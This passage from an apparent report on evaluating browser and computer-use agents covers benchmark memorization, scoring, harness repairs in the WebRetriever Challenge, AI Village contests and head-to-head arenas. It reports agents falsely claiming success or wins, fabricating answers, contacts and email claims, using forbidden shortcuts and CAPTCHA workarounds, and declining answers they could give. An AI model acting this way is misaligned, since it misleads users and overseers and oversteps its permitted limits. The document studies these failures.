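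A benchmark's instructions can lower scores too. Those for AssistantBench include not guessing. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had the information it needed, because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

### Answering from memory

Another weakness of search benchmarks such as BrowseComp is that a model may be able to answer from memory instead of searching. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu measured this in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026).

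Six models tried to answer BrowseComp questions without web access. Each had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. On a Chinese counterpart of the test, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0%. GPT-4o scored 0.6% on BrowseComp in 2025, so models now seem able to answer far more of the questions from memory, even allowing for the extra attempts. Broad knowledge of papers, films and institutions may be enough to do this, even if the questions weren't in the training data.

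Next, the researchers gave the models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents, but removed every document that supported the right answer. The average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2%. They take this as a sign that the agents use search mainly to confirm guesses and struggle when they find no confirmation. That seems plausible, though an agent that drops a guess after finding no support for it isn't necessarily behaving badly.

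The search logs are more direct evidence. More than half of the queries from every model examined were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The team then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. People solved 31% of them, about the same as the 30% they solved on BrowseComp. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, GPT-5.4 averaged 43.2%, down from 72.1% on BrowseComp, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 fell from 77.3% to 41.5%. The ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%) but scored lower on the new questions (33.9% to 37.6%).

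These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% on BrowseComp comes from memory. It suggests that a BrowseComp score overstates how well an agent would find new information. Prior knowledge also helps in real research, but not with last week's news. The new questions will also become answerable from memory as later models train on newer text. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, addresses this by having agents write new questions from recent facts and retire overexposed ones.

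An agent with web access can also look up a benchmark's published answers. Kapoor and colleagues found agents doing this on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

### Partial credit and repeated attempts

Even when every run is graded correctly, all-or-nothing scoring hides how far a failed run got. Gan and colleagues split each task into subgoals and calculated the share completed after every action. They found that many failed runs had made substantial progress early on. The share can also fall, for instance when an agent overwrites a correct entry.

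How repeated attempts are counted can change a score considerably. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%, and its chance of succeeding all four times is 0.6⁴ = 13%. Real attempts aren't independent, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In the Harbin and Xiaohongshu tests, MiniMax M2.5 with tools averaged 60.4% on BrowseComp over four attempts, and it got 73.0% of the questions right at least once. That 12.6-point gap is much smaller than independence would give, but still larger than most gaps between neighboring agents on a leaderboard. Harness differences and chance, which the next section covers, also affect scores.

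### One set of runs, two scores

Suppose an agent has to make five restaurant bookings and get the restaurant, date, time and party size right in each. It tries each booking twice, with these invented results.

| Booking | Details right, attempt 1 | Details right, attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| E | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

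The same attempts can produce different scores depending on how a developer counts them. For example, an agent might try each of five bookings twice, with four details to get right each time. One developer counts an attempt only if all four details are right and averages over all ten attempts. Four attempts qualify, so the score is 40%. Another developer gives partial credit and keeps the better attempt at each booking. The agent's better attempts get all four details right on three bookings and three details right on the other two, which makes 18 out of 20, or 90%.

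Both calculations are correct, but the 40% is the useful figure for someone who wants a table, because a booking for the wrong night is no good even if the other three details are right. The 90% also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt was better. A user with two confirmation emails may not know until they reach the restaurant.

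## What did the WebRetriever Challenge show about why agents fail?

A browser agent's score doesn't show whether its failures came from the model's poor choices or from a harness that mishandled good ones. The WebRetriever Challenge, held in August and September 2026, offers unusually direct evidence on this, because the runner-up entered four times with the same model and changed only the harness. Its score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100, so faults in the harness clearly caused many of the early failures. It is less clear how much each repair raised the score, or how much the best models of December 2026 would gain from the same repairs.

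Mininglamp Technology (2026), a Chinese company, organized the challenge with Peking University and other institutions. It offered $15,000 in prizes and let anyone enter. Teams submitted their code, and the organizers ran it on 100 hidden tasks on live websites. According to the runner-up, Han, each team could have one run a day for a week, with the best run counting, and learned only its total score.

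Teams had to choose a model from an approved list, where the newest Anthropic model was Claude 4.6. Each agent started on a given page and had to use that site's own controls. The rules banned search engines, direct requests for the site's underlying data, stored answers and second attempts at a task. Agents got no partial credit, and the organizers reviewed the runs and the code by hand before confirming a score.

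### Reaching the page without getting the answer

The challenge drew on *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites in fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Most are navigation tasks, in which the agent only has to reach the right page with the right filters set. Another 100 are harder answer tasks, in which the agent also has to report what the page shows. The challenge used new answer tasks.

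In one answer task, the agent has to open MIT's course catalog for 2021–22, find the algorithms course numbered 6.006 and list its required prerequisites, keeping any "or" between them. Another asks which European city in a property firm's tracker had the lowest office rents and was also expected to have rising rents. The team chose less popular sources and documents with several versions, so that a search engine's summary wouldn't contain the answer. If the answer is a list, one missing item makes it wrong.

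When Dong, Fu and colleagues tested models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page in 43% of the answer tasks but gave the right answer in only 21%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 34% and 16%. So about half the time that the agents reached the right page, they still didn't give the right answer. The agents also misread pages in the navigation tasks. One agent, asked to look up Stephen Curry's scoring in his latest game, clicked on the figure for more detail when the answer was already on the screen.

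Unfamiliarity with the sites explains only part of the navigation failures. The team wrote operating manuals from successful runs and gave them to the agents. Gemini's success rate on navigation tasks rose from 40.9% to 49.2%, so it still failed about half of them even with the manuals.

Newer models do better. Han cites a September 2026 leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores 47% on the answer tasks and Kimi K3 scores 28%. Those scores are still far below those on older live-web benchmarks. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists an agent called Hark at 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web in August 2026, under human evaluation. The gap is most likely because the WebRetriever Challenge uses obscure sites and requires an exact answer, while many Online-Mind2Web tasks end once the right page or product is on the screen.

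### The two leading entries

The winning agent, described in *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2026), scored 59%. It runs on Qwen3.7-Plus and works mainly from the accessibility tree. When the text isn't enough, the agent takes a screenshot and asks a specific question about it, such as which bar in a chart is the tallest. If it has to click something that appears only in the screenshot, the harness draws a grid of 16 columns and 12 rows over the image to help the model estimate the position.

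Li and colleagues put much of their work into keeping the agent running. It operated eight browsers at once, and a program restarted any that froze so the remaining tasks could continue. The harness shortened very long pages, keeping the main content and the buttons, and summarized old steps when the model's input filled up. They didn't test the system with individual parts removed, so we can't tell which of these measures led to the win. The agent had no separate check on its answers, and a "success" in its own log meant only that it had finished normally and given a reply.

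Han's agent, WebFovea, came second with 57. It used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a nearly opposite design, working from screenshots and only occasionally checking page text. The two systems finished two points apart, so the challenge doesn't settle whether agents should work from screenshots or page structure.

### Where good decisions went wrong

Han started from a template that the organizers gave every team. It was written for another model, UI-TARS 1.5, and with Claude it solved none of the ten tasks Han tried it on. He traced many of the failures to the harness's four jobs in each round, which he calls parsing, execution, feedback and observation.

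Some runs failed because the harness parsed the model's replies incorrectly. The model sometimes ended a reply with a stray marker of the kind that separates turns in a chat, and the harness treated it as part of the text to enter. In one task, the agent had to find Ireland's consumer price index for June 2022. The harness typed the marker into the site's filter box, which then found no matches. The model identified the problem but kept producing the marker, probably because its earlier replies were still in its input, and ran out of steps. This error occurred in 15 of 305 local runs. Only one of the 13 that Han could score succeeded, compared with 41.7% of the unaffected runs. The harness now deletes the markers.

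**Execution.** Every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. The harness took 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screenshots, but the service that supplied the model shrank them to about 1,440 by 810. The model gave positions on the smaller image, and the harness applied them unchanged to the full-size page. For example, to click "Movie" on a search page of the film site IMDb, the model chose the point (284, 396), when the correct point on the full-size page was (379, 528). Han found the fault after noticing that none of 1,312 clicks had landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen.

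With this repair, the agent solved 20 of 24 test tasks, up from 8, including all 8 it had solved before. If the new version had been no better, and each of the 12 tasks that changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, the chance of all 12 improving would have been (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 4,000. The new version included other changes too, but Han reasonably attributes most of the gain to the coordinate repair. Misplaced clicks had kept the agent repeating itself without progress, and the share of tasks on which it ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4% with the new version.

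After each action, the harness checked whether the page had changed and sent the model a note if it hadn't. At first it checked only the main page and not the pages embedded in it, which many sites use to display charts. After a successful click inside an embedded page, the harness still sent the note, and the model abandoned the action.

**Observation.** The template already supported hovering over a chart to reveal its values, but its instructions to the model didn't list this action. Once the instructions listed it and the coordinates were corrected, the agent solved four of five tasks that needed it, up from none.

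Some tasks needed several of these repairs. In one, which no earlier version had solved, the agent had to find Bolivia's 2024 score for "group grievance" on an embedded dashboard. Its first click on "Bolivia" did nothing. After the second, the harness detected that the embedded page hadn't changed and sent the click directly to the country's entry in the list. The dashboard redrew, and the agent hovered over the chart and read the answer, 6.7.

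### Repairs that didn't help

Some failures came from the model, not the harness. Han picked ten tasks in which the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, and added notes telling the model that nothing had changed. The agent still solved none of them and again used 400 steps in total. The model mentioned the notes in its written reasoning, so the information had reached it, but it repeated the action anyway.

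Han then limited how often the agent could use certain actions, such as ten text searches per task, and the harness blocked any further uses with an explanation. He also tried a cruder rule that ended a task after six steps without a change, but removed it because it stopped one run that would have succeeded and rescued none.

A tool for checking numbers against the page's text also did not help, which suggests that an agent may not check its work well just because it can. The agent used the tool in five of six test tasks, but it corrected none of them. The model tended to search for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements.

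Raising the step limit from 40 to 65 didn't help an early version of the agent either. When Han raised it from 40 to 80 for a later version, the agent solved four of eight tasks, up from at most one. He blames the first result on the outdated code, which makes sense because an agent whose clicks miss will waste any extra steps.

Han also sorted the 100 public answer tasks by the best result that any version achieved:

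| Best result | Tasks (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 55 |
| Site unreachable from Han's network | 16 |
| Reference answer outdated or defined differently | 13 |
| Page or control that the agent couldn't handle | 10 |
| Wrong decision or route not found | 3 |

The three tasks in the last row may understate how often the model's judgment was at fault, because a task counts here as a right answer even if the model chose badly in four runs and well in a fifth. The agent could complete most of these tasks at least once, but the tally doesn't measure how often the model made poor decisions in a single run, which is what matters to someone who runs a task only once.

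### Right answers by forbidden routes

An early version of WebFovea could open any web address, and Han found that it did so 692 times in a run of 70 practice tasks. It visited search engines in 21 tasks and requested data directly from a site's servers in 18. These shortcuts produced 58% of its correct answers. A judge that checked only the answers would have counted them as successes at operating websites.

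Whether such shortcuts matter depends on what the score is for. Someone who only wants last June's inflation rate may be happy to get it from the statistics office's data service. But many sites offer no such route, and a score inflated by shortcuts is weak evidence of how the agent would do there. The agent could also have given answers with no source at all. In one run, the model invented an entire session in its first reply, including the site's responses, and the harness submitted the made-up answer.

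Han dealt with this mainly by limiting the agent's actions. The final version has no action for opening a web address or running code, and the harness carries out only the first action in each reply. In the last practice run before the final submission, the agent reached every final page through the site's own controls. The organizers' reviewers deducted no points.

### What the rise from 31 to 57 can prove

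| Run | Score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 29 | 31 | corrected coordinates, dropdown menus, hovering, no shortcuts |
| August 31 | 41 | text search, going back a page, better sharing of tasks between browsers |
| September 1 | 46 | stray markers removed, more reliable typing, checking of page text |
| September 2 | 57 | clicks in embedded pages, 80 steps per task, retries when the model's service failed |

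Each version ran once on 100 tasks, so chance affects every score. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For WebFovea's final score:

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 100) = 0.0495, and 1.96 × 0.0495 = 0.097

If the 100 tasks are a fair sample of similar tasks, the agent's true success rate is probably within about 10 points of its measured score, between 47% and 67%.

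A difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score, because both contain error. Assuming the runs are independent, the 26-point rise from the first to the last has a margin of about 13 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. But the individual steps of 10, 5 and 11 points each have a margin of 13 or 14, so none of them alone is good evidence that the changes made that day helped. If the hidden tasks were the same each time, these margins are probably somewhat too wide, because a hard task is then hard for every version.

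The gap between first and second place is also weak evidence that the winner was the better agent. If the two agents had different results on 20 of the tasks, a two-point lead would mean that the winner succeeded on 11 of those and WebFovea on 9, which is about as informative as 11 heads in 20 coin tosses.

Part of the rise came from finishing more tasks rather than from better clicking or reading. The first version finished 79 of its 100 tasks before time ran out, and the second finished 97. At the first version's accuracy of 31 in 79, finishing 97 would have produced about 38 right answers, so the extra tasks account for about seven of the ten points gained on August 31. That is still an effect of the harness, but it reflects scheduling rather than the model being right and the click being wrong.

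In another way, the 26-point rise understates the harness's effect, because Han had already corrected the coordinates before the first official run. That was probably the most valuable repair. He never submitted the original template, so its score is unknown. However, the template was designed for a different model, which gave Han more to repair. A developer who starts with a harness designed for Claude should expect a smaller gain.

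Testing each change in a separate run would have made the evidence much stronger, but running 100 tasks cost Han $170 to $230, and the organizers allowed only one official run a day. He tested most changes on 1 to 24 tasks and says these results show only a direction.

Finally, Opus 4.6 was not the best model available even in September. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Anthropic's computer-use setup scored 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% with Opus 4.8. The setup may have changed between those runs, but a better model seems to have raised the score at least as much as all of Han's official improvements did. Newer models may also avoid some of his problems, such as the stray markers, but they would not avoid the coordinate fault, because the harness itself moves the click.

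### Other evidence on harnesses

Studies of other agents also suggest that the harness can change a score a great deal. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published WebArena results for GPT-4o, which range from 19.2% in one harness to 54.6% in another. *WebChallenger* reports large gains on several web benchmarks from giving open models a better harness without further training.

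Most of the more careful comparisons concern coding agents, where tests are easier to repeat. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one study in which the scores of five harnesses with the same model differed by up to 27.4 points, and another in which the scores of six differed by up to 23.8. But some of that spread, like WebFovea's poor start, came from how a harness was connected to the benchmark rather than from the harness itself. One harness in the first study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

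A harness that helps one model may not help another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that no harness consistently performed best, and that whether a harness helped or hurt depended on the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that switching harnesses can reverse the ranking of two models on the same benchmark. Han's repairs to the template would probably help most agents that work from screenshots, but some address quirks of Claude and its service, and he tested no other model.

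Some evidence also suggests that harnesses matter less as models improve. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), the coding harness SWE-agent beat a minimal one by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more elaborate harness called OpenCode scored 34.3 and the minimal one 33.7. But the weakest models also gained little from OpenCode, perhaps because they couldn't make use of it. In the *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests with images, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.57), but with only seven models, that could easily be chance.

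The type of task also matters. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found that a harness that shortens old results helped coding agents a lot when the model had little room for input, but made little difference on two standard benchmarks when it had plenty. Browser agents on long tasks often seem to be short of room too, since every new page or screenshot takes up some of it. If so, better harnesses may keep helping on long browser tasks after they have stopped mattering for short ones.

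Recent results on long tasks show smaller differences between harnesses than Han's. WeaveBench has 114 long tasks that combine screen use with code, and Yutori's *WeaveBench Leaderboard* (2026) lists the same models in several harnesses as of July. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 35.1% in OpenClaw, a difference of seven tasks. GPT-5.5 ranged from 31.6% to 35.1% across three harnesses, a difference of four tasks. Both gaps are well within sampling error. All of these harnesses worked, whereas Han started with one that put every click in the wrong place.

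## How do agents fare in open-ended contests and head-to-head votes?

In 2025, agents did badly when they had several days to pursue a goal and had to choose the steps themselves. Newer agents stay on task much longer, but they often keep working when the work no longer serves the goal. Most of this evidence comes from the AI Village, a public project that has run since April 2025. For shorter open-ended tasks, researchers have built platforms where people watch two agents attempt the same task and vote for the better one. Those votes cover only agents from 2025 and earlier.

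### How the AI Village works

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, started the Village with four agents. Each has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat. The staff post a new goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity, and then mostly leave the agents alone. The agents can run commands and install programs as well as browse, but much of their work in 2025 was on websites.

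The agents work on each goal for far longer than a model's input can cover, so they depend on notes. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that after every 40 actions the harness prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and the agent then starts afresh with those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. If an agent leaves its Twitter account out of its notes, it may never post there again.

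### The store contest

From June 26 to July 16, 2025, four agents competed to run the most profitable merchandise store, using a service called Printful that makes products to order. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the final results:

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

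All four made a profit, but none understood its store very well. Opus claimed about twice as many sales as it had, apparently because it misread the sales page. OpenAI's o3 spent the first few days giving the other agents technical advice, most of it made up, instead of opening a store. By the end it had eight orders but believed it had none. Gemini spent most of two weeks failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these misses in its notes as faults in the site, so it expected more faults and kept thinking it had found them. After the contest, a customer reported buying a shirt in XS because the store offered no other size. The agents hadn't realized they had to select each size separately.

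Profit is also a poor measure of skill at running a store, because many customers already followed the Village. An agent that amused its audience could sell more shirts without running its store any better.

### The games contest

On August 18, 2025, seven agents received the goal "Complete as many games as possible in a week" and had three hours a day for five days to pursue it. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that they won no games.

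| Agent | What it mostly did | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minesweeper | misread the board; spent a day and a half on a score spreadsheet |
| o3 | looked for an old spreadsheet | abandoned the goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | tried more than 19 games | took its own mistakes for bugs and moved on |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2048, a number-sliding puzzle | often misread the board |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mahjong solitaire, Sudoku | chose tiles that didn't match; made logical errors |
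| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2048 | gave up on four other games and didn't finish this one |
| Grok 4 | chess, Minesweeper | wrote its actions in a format the harness couldn't use |

Some of these failures had little to do with games. For example, o3 spent the week looking for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. Its notes were full of unfinished tasks about the spreadsheet, and it added the new goal without deleting them. When the staff reminded it of the goal, it played one session of 2048 and went back to searching. Gemini had been told to assume that problems were its own fault, which helped for a while. But the instruction lost its meaning as Gemini repeatedly rewrote its notes, and it began blaming the sites again.

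The harness also contributed, because it allowed only one action every few seconds, and Gemini lost at Tetris almost immediately. Binksmith also points out that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can finish Pokémon Red with a harness built for that game. The contest therefore shows how these models played with general tools, and isn't evidence that they couldn't play.

Two of the agents falsely claimed to have won. Opus 4 said it had flagged all ten mines in Minesweeper when it had flagged four and the counter on the screen still showed six. Opus 4.1 said it had won at Mahjong when it hadn't matched a single pair of tiles.

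AI Digest's accounts of the contest disagree. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* names Opus 4 as the winner and the only model with a "skillful" win. Binksmith also considers Opus 4 the most impressive player, because it solved one of the six word puzzles in a game called Hurdle. That puzzle may be the win Tekofsky means, in which case the two differ only on whether part of a game counts as a win. Neither explains the discrepancy. Tekofsky also describes agents copying each other's choice of games after hearing which ones the others were beating.

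The project's public timeline is less reliable than either account because a language model writes its summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain errors. According to the timeline, Opus 4.1 probably won the games contest by finishing the Mahjong game, but this repeats the agent's false claim. It also states that Gemini never listed a product in the store contest, although Gemini received four orders.

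### What improved by the end of 2025

Tekofsky's review, which covers 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025, describes a large improvement. o3 had left its tasks to work on spreadsheets and made up resources such as a phone, but GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro had once published a plea for help because it had concluded it was trapped, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, producing 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 for an online museum and playing 15 games to Sonnet's 8 in a chess tournament.

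Those counts reflect speed more than quality. The only checkmates in the chess tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. Earlier that fall, the agents had recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, but it had no control condition. Tekofsky also notes that even the later agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

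### Invented claims and unwanted emails

In October and November 2025, the agents built a website that helps people check which benefits they qualify for, and then a daily puzzle game. To promote them, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and other organizations. Most of the emails contained made-up claims, such as users that the game didn't have or partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

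Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, traces one of these claims to a polite, probably automatic rejection from the charity Heifer International. The agents took the reply as a sign that their website was useful and noted it as something to mention in later emails. Eventually they were telling people that Heifer was using the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The claim could have grown this way without any agent planning to deceive anyone, since each could take the previous version from its notes as fact.

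AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. It found 64 cases, about one in every 1,700 summaries, in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. The search could only find intentions that the agents had written down, so the count is a poor measure of how often they made false claims. A later section covers how often agents in general falsely report success.

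In December, the agents were asked to perform acts of kindness and sent thank-you emails that some recipients considered spam. AI Digest now requires its agents to get staff approval before contacting people who haven't written to them first. Binksmith says agents often overestimated how valuable their messages would be to the recipient, or didn't consider it.

### The Village in 2026

The 2026 agents are more capable, but their results on open-ended goals are still mixed. In spring 2026, AI Digest repeated its first goal, raising money for charity. The new agents raised $510, compared with $1,984 in 2025. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had been the main donors. Viewers in 2025 could also talk to the agents and help them, whereas the 2026 agents worked alone. The 2026 agents produced better material,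 including several websites and a promotional video.

But the agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which don't have money to give. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching donors, although the restrictions on contacting people made donors harder to reach.

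When agents ran YouTube channels for a week in May, they initially uploaded so many videos that the staff stepped in. According to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), the agents then started reviewing each other's videos, and some published careful work. GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because it wasn't satisfied with the quality. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* describes a later model whose goal was to get as many views as possible, but which had decided by its second day not to upload on a schedule or chase engagement.

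AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, from late November, is the most recent detailed record. The agent it describes joined the Village on September 1 to write a paper on AI safety and get it cited as often as possible. Within a day it had collected about 350,000 events from the Village's logs, and it wrote a study of whether agents have done what they say they have. The Village's agents managed nothing close to this in 2025. It then released 25 versions of the paper and spent five weeks recording download figures every day. After ten weeks the paper had 291 downloads and no citations. Ten weeks is too short to expect many citations, but the agent itself concluded that its daily record measured "almost nothing about citations".

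According to Kozobarich, agents have no dependable way to tell when an open-ended goal is complete, so they rely on something they can observe instead, such as the number of checks performed. Some then produce far too much, and others stop early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes before the end of the day after repeatedly promising to make progress. Kozobarich's explanation fits the 2026 cases better than the 2025 explanations do, because misreading the screen doesn't account for 25 versions of a paper.

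The study by Fable 5.1 also found that the Village's agents have largely moved from graphical interfaces to typed commands. In the chess tournament, most of the agents likewise stopped using the website and played through its programming interface. The Village's latest results are therefore good evidence about long, open-ended work but weaker evidence about browser use.

### How far the Village's results generalize

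AI Digest describes its results as existence proofs: they show what agents can do, not how often they do it. Each model usually has one instance with one set of notes, so an odd habit might come from the model itself or from a note it wrote months earlier. Gemini's tendency to treat websites as broken could have either cause. A fair test would start several fresh copies of Gemini on the same goal and count how many developed the same tendency.

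The agents also affect each other's results. In 2025, o3 made up a list of 93 contacts for an event, and all the agents lost more than eight hours looking for it. A strong agent may therefore do better alone, although in the few solo runs AI Digest has tried, one agent typically did about as well as the whole group.

The harness seems to be a smaller problem here than in the WebRetriever Challenge. For four months, AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference. That comparison was informal, and an agent would probably still do better at a given kind of task with a harness built for it.

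The comparison between the two fundraisers also lacks controls, because the models, the audience, the rules on contacting people and the novelty of the idea all changed. The fall from $1,984 to $510 is therefore no evidence that newer agents are worse at fundraising. A rise would also have been poor evidence of improvement.

### BrowserArena

Head-to-head platforms don't run agents for as long, but they compare them more fairly. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), people submit a task that requires using websites, such as comparing bus fares from Boston to New York. The platform gives the task to two randomly chosen models in the same harness, Browser Use. The person sees both answers and an animation of each run, then votes for one model or a tie.

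The team kept 109 tasks from 98 paid participants. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first among five models, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, although it was the only one that couldn't take screenshots as input. The ranking is not very reliable, because the tasks were spread over ten possible pairs of models and each pair was compared only about 11 times.

Participants also marked the individual steps that went wrong, which is probably the more useful part of the study. Anupam and colleagues grouped these comments, picked three recurring failures, and wrote new tasks to study each one:

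- **CAPTCHAs.** The team used 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked their agents. Most models tried a direct link, a Google search or a new tab. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of ways around the block, including a public proxy and the Internet Archive.
- **Pop-up banners.** On 80 tasks on the BBC's site, a privacy notice covered part of the page. R1 never noticed it, yet reported the task complete more often than any other model.
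- **Going directly to an address.** An agent sometimes opens a site it already knows when a search would have led to an easier one. This was rare on the 100 trivia questions that the team used to study it, where most agents searched first.

The trivia result suggests that the last of these depends heavily on the task. The team also warns that all three may depend on the harness, and the agents might have met fewer CAPTCHAs on a different internet connection.

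Anupam and colleagues then tested whether models could replace the voters. They showed the runs from 25 tasks to new participants and to two models, and compared their verdicts with the original votes. The new participants' majority verdict matched the original vote 63.2% of the time, GPT-4o's 68% and o4-mini's 58%. They conclude that there is a sizable gap between models and people, but these figures don't show one. GPT-4o matched the original votes slightly more often than the new participants did, and the difference of five points is only about one of the 25 tasks.

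The better argument for human voters is that they disagreed mostly about when to call a tie. Once the team excluded ties, the new majority matched the original vote every time. The paper gives no comparable figure for the models. GPT-4o also did better with only the written log of each run (79%) than with only the animation (48%), so at least this older model had trouble following a run from the animation alone.

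### Computer Agent Arena

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to whole computers in a larger study. Each participant chose Windows or Linux, set up the desktop with their own files or websites, and wrote a task. Two anonymous agents attempted it on identical virtual machines. The participant then watched both recordings, said whether each agent had completed the task, and voted. The team kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 people.

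Like BrowserArena, the study turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each agent has a fixed strength and that the gap in strength determines how often one beats another. On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is an agent's rating. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 and OpenAI's Operator fourth with 1,064. The gap of 103 points means that voters should prefer Claude in about 64% of their meetings, counting a tie as half a win.

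The agents ranked differently in the votes than on standard benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second in the votes, above Operator and UI-TARS-1.5, but ranked below both on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, had scored 60.1% on a version of OSWorld, but people in the arena judged that it completed 41.8% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often used code for jobs that needed only a few clicks, and that the resulting errors didn't appear on the screen.

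Part of the difference comes from the tasks. People's requests averaged about 17 words and left out more details than benchmark tasks do. When the team separated 1,000 tasks into those that resembled OSWorld and those that didn't, the agents ranked differently in the two groups, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet led both.

Task completion was the best predictor of the vote. When both agents succeeded, people didn't consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This doesn't prove that asking questions wins votes, because Claude Sonnet 4 was among the agents that asked well and may have won for other reasons.

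### What a vote measures

A vote can compare attempts at a task that has no correct answer, such as planning the evening out for visiting clients, because the person who made the request can say which plan looks better. That person also knows what the request meant, while a benchmark's judge has only the wording. Voters can also consider things that a success rate usually doesn't reflect, such as useful partial progress or a mistake that the agent noticed and repaired.

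A head-to-head vote doesn't show whether either agent is good enough to use. Claude Sonnet 4 led Computer Agent Arena even though people judged that it completed only 52.0% of its tasks. BrowserArena ignored votes that both agents were bad, because the team wanted to measure partial progress, so an agent could win there by getting further on a task that both failed. Ratings also depend on which other agents take part, so ratings from different arenas can't be compared.

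People also vote on what they can see. The new participants in BrowserArena took 57 seconds on average to choose between two runs, which may not be long enough to notice a wrong date on a booking. R1 often reported success on pages it couldn't fully read, and those reports may have helped it finish first, though Anupam and colleagues didn't test this. A program that checks the booking would catch the wrong date. The success rate is therefore the better guide for a restaurant table, while a vote may be the only practical measure for the clients' evening.

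## Why are long tasks on live websites still difficult?

On long tasks in 2026, strong agents usually did much of the work but got part of it wrong. They dropped a requirement, missed a message or stopped before the last click, and any of these is a failure when the user needs the whole job done. Other failures had little to do with skill, because many real sites block automated visitors. Agents are improving, though. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of tasks completed in full rose from 20.6% in June to about 42% in September, partly because the test changed.

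### Everyday tasks on live sites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites without letting them place real orders. For each task, a person first did the job and identified the message the browser sends to submit the order or form. During an agent's run, a browser extension blocked and saved that message but let all other traffic through. A language model then judged the run by comparing it with the person's.

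In April 2026, the best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. Steel.dev still listed no higher score in mid-November, probably because of a lack of new runs.

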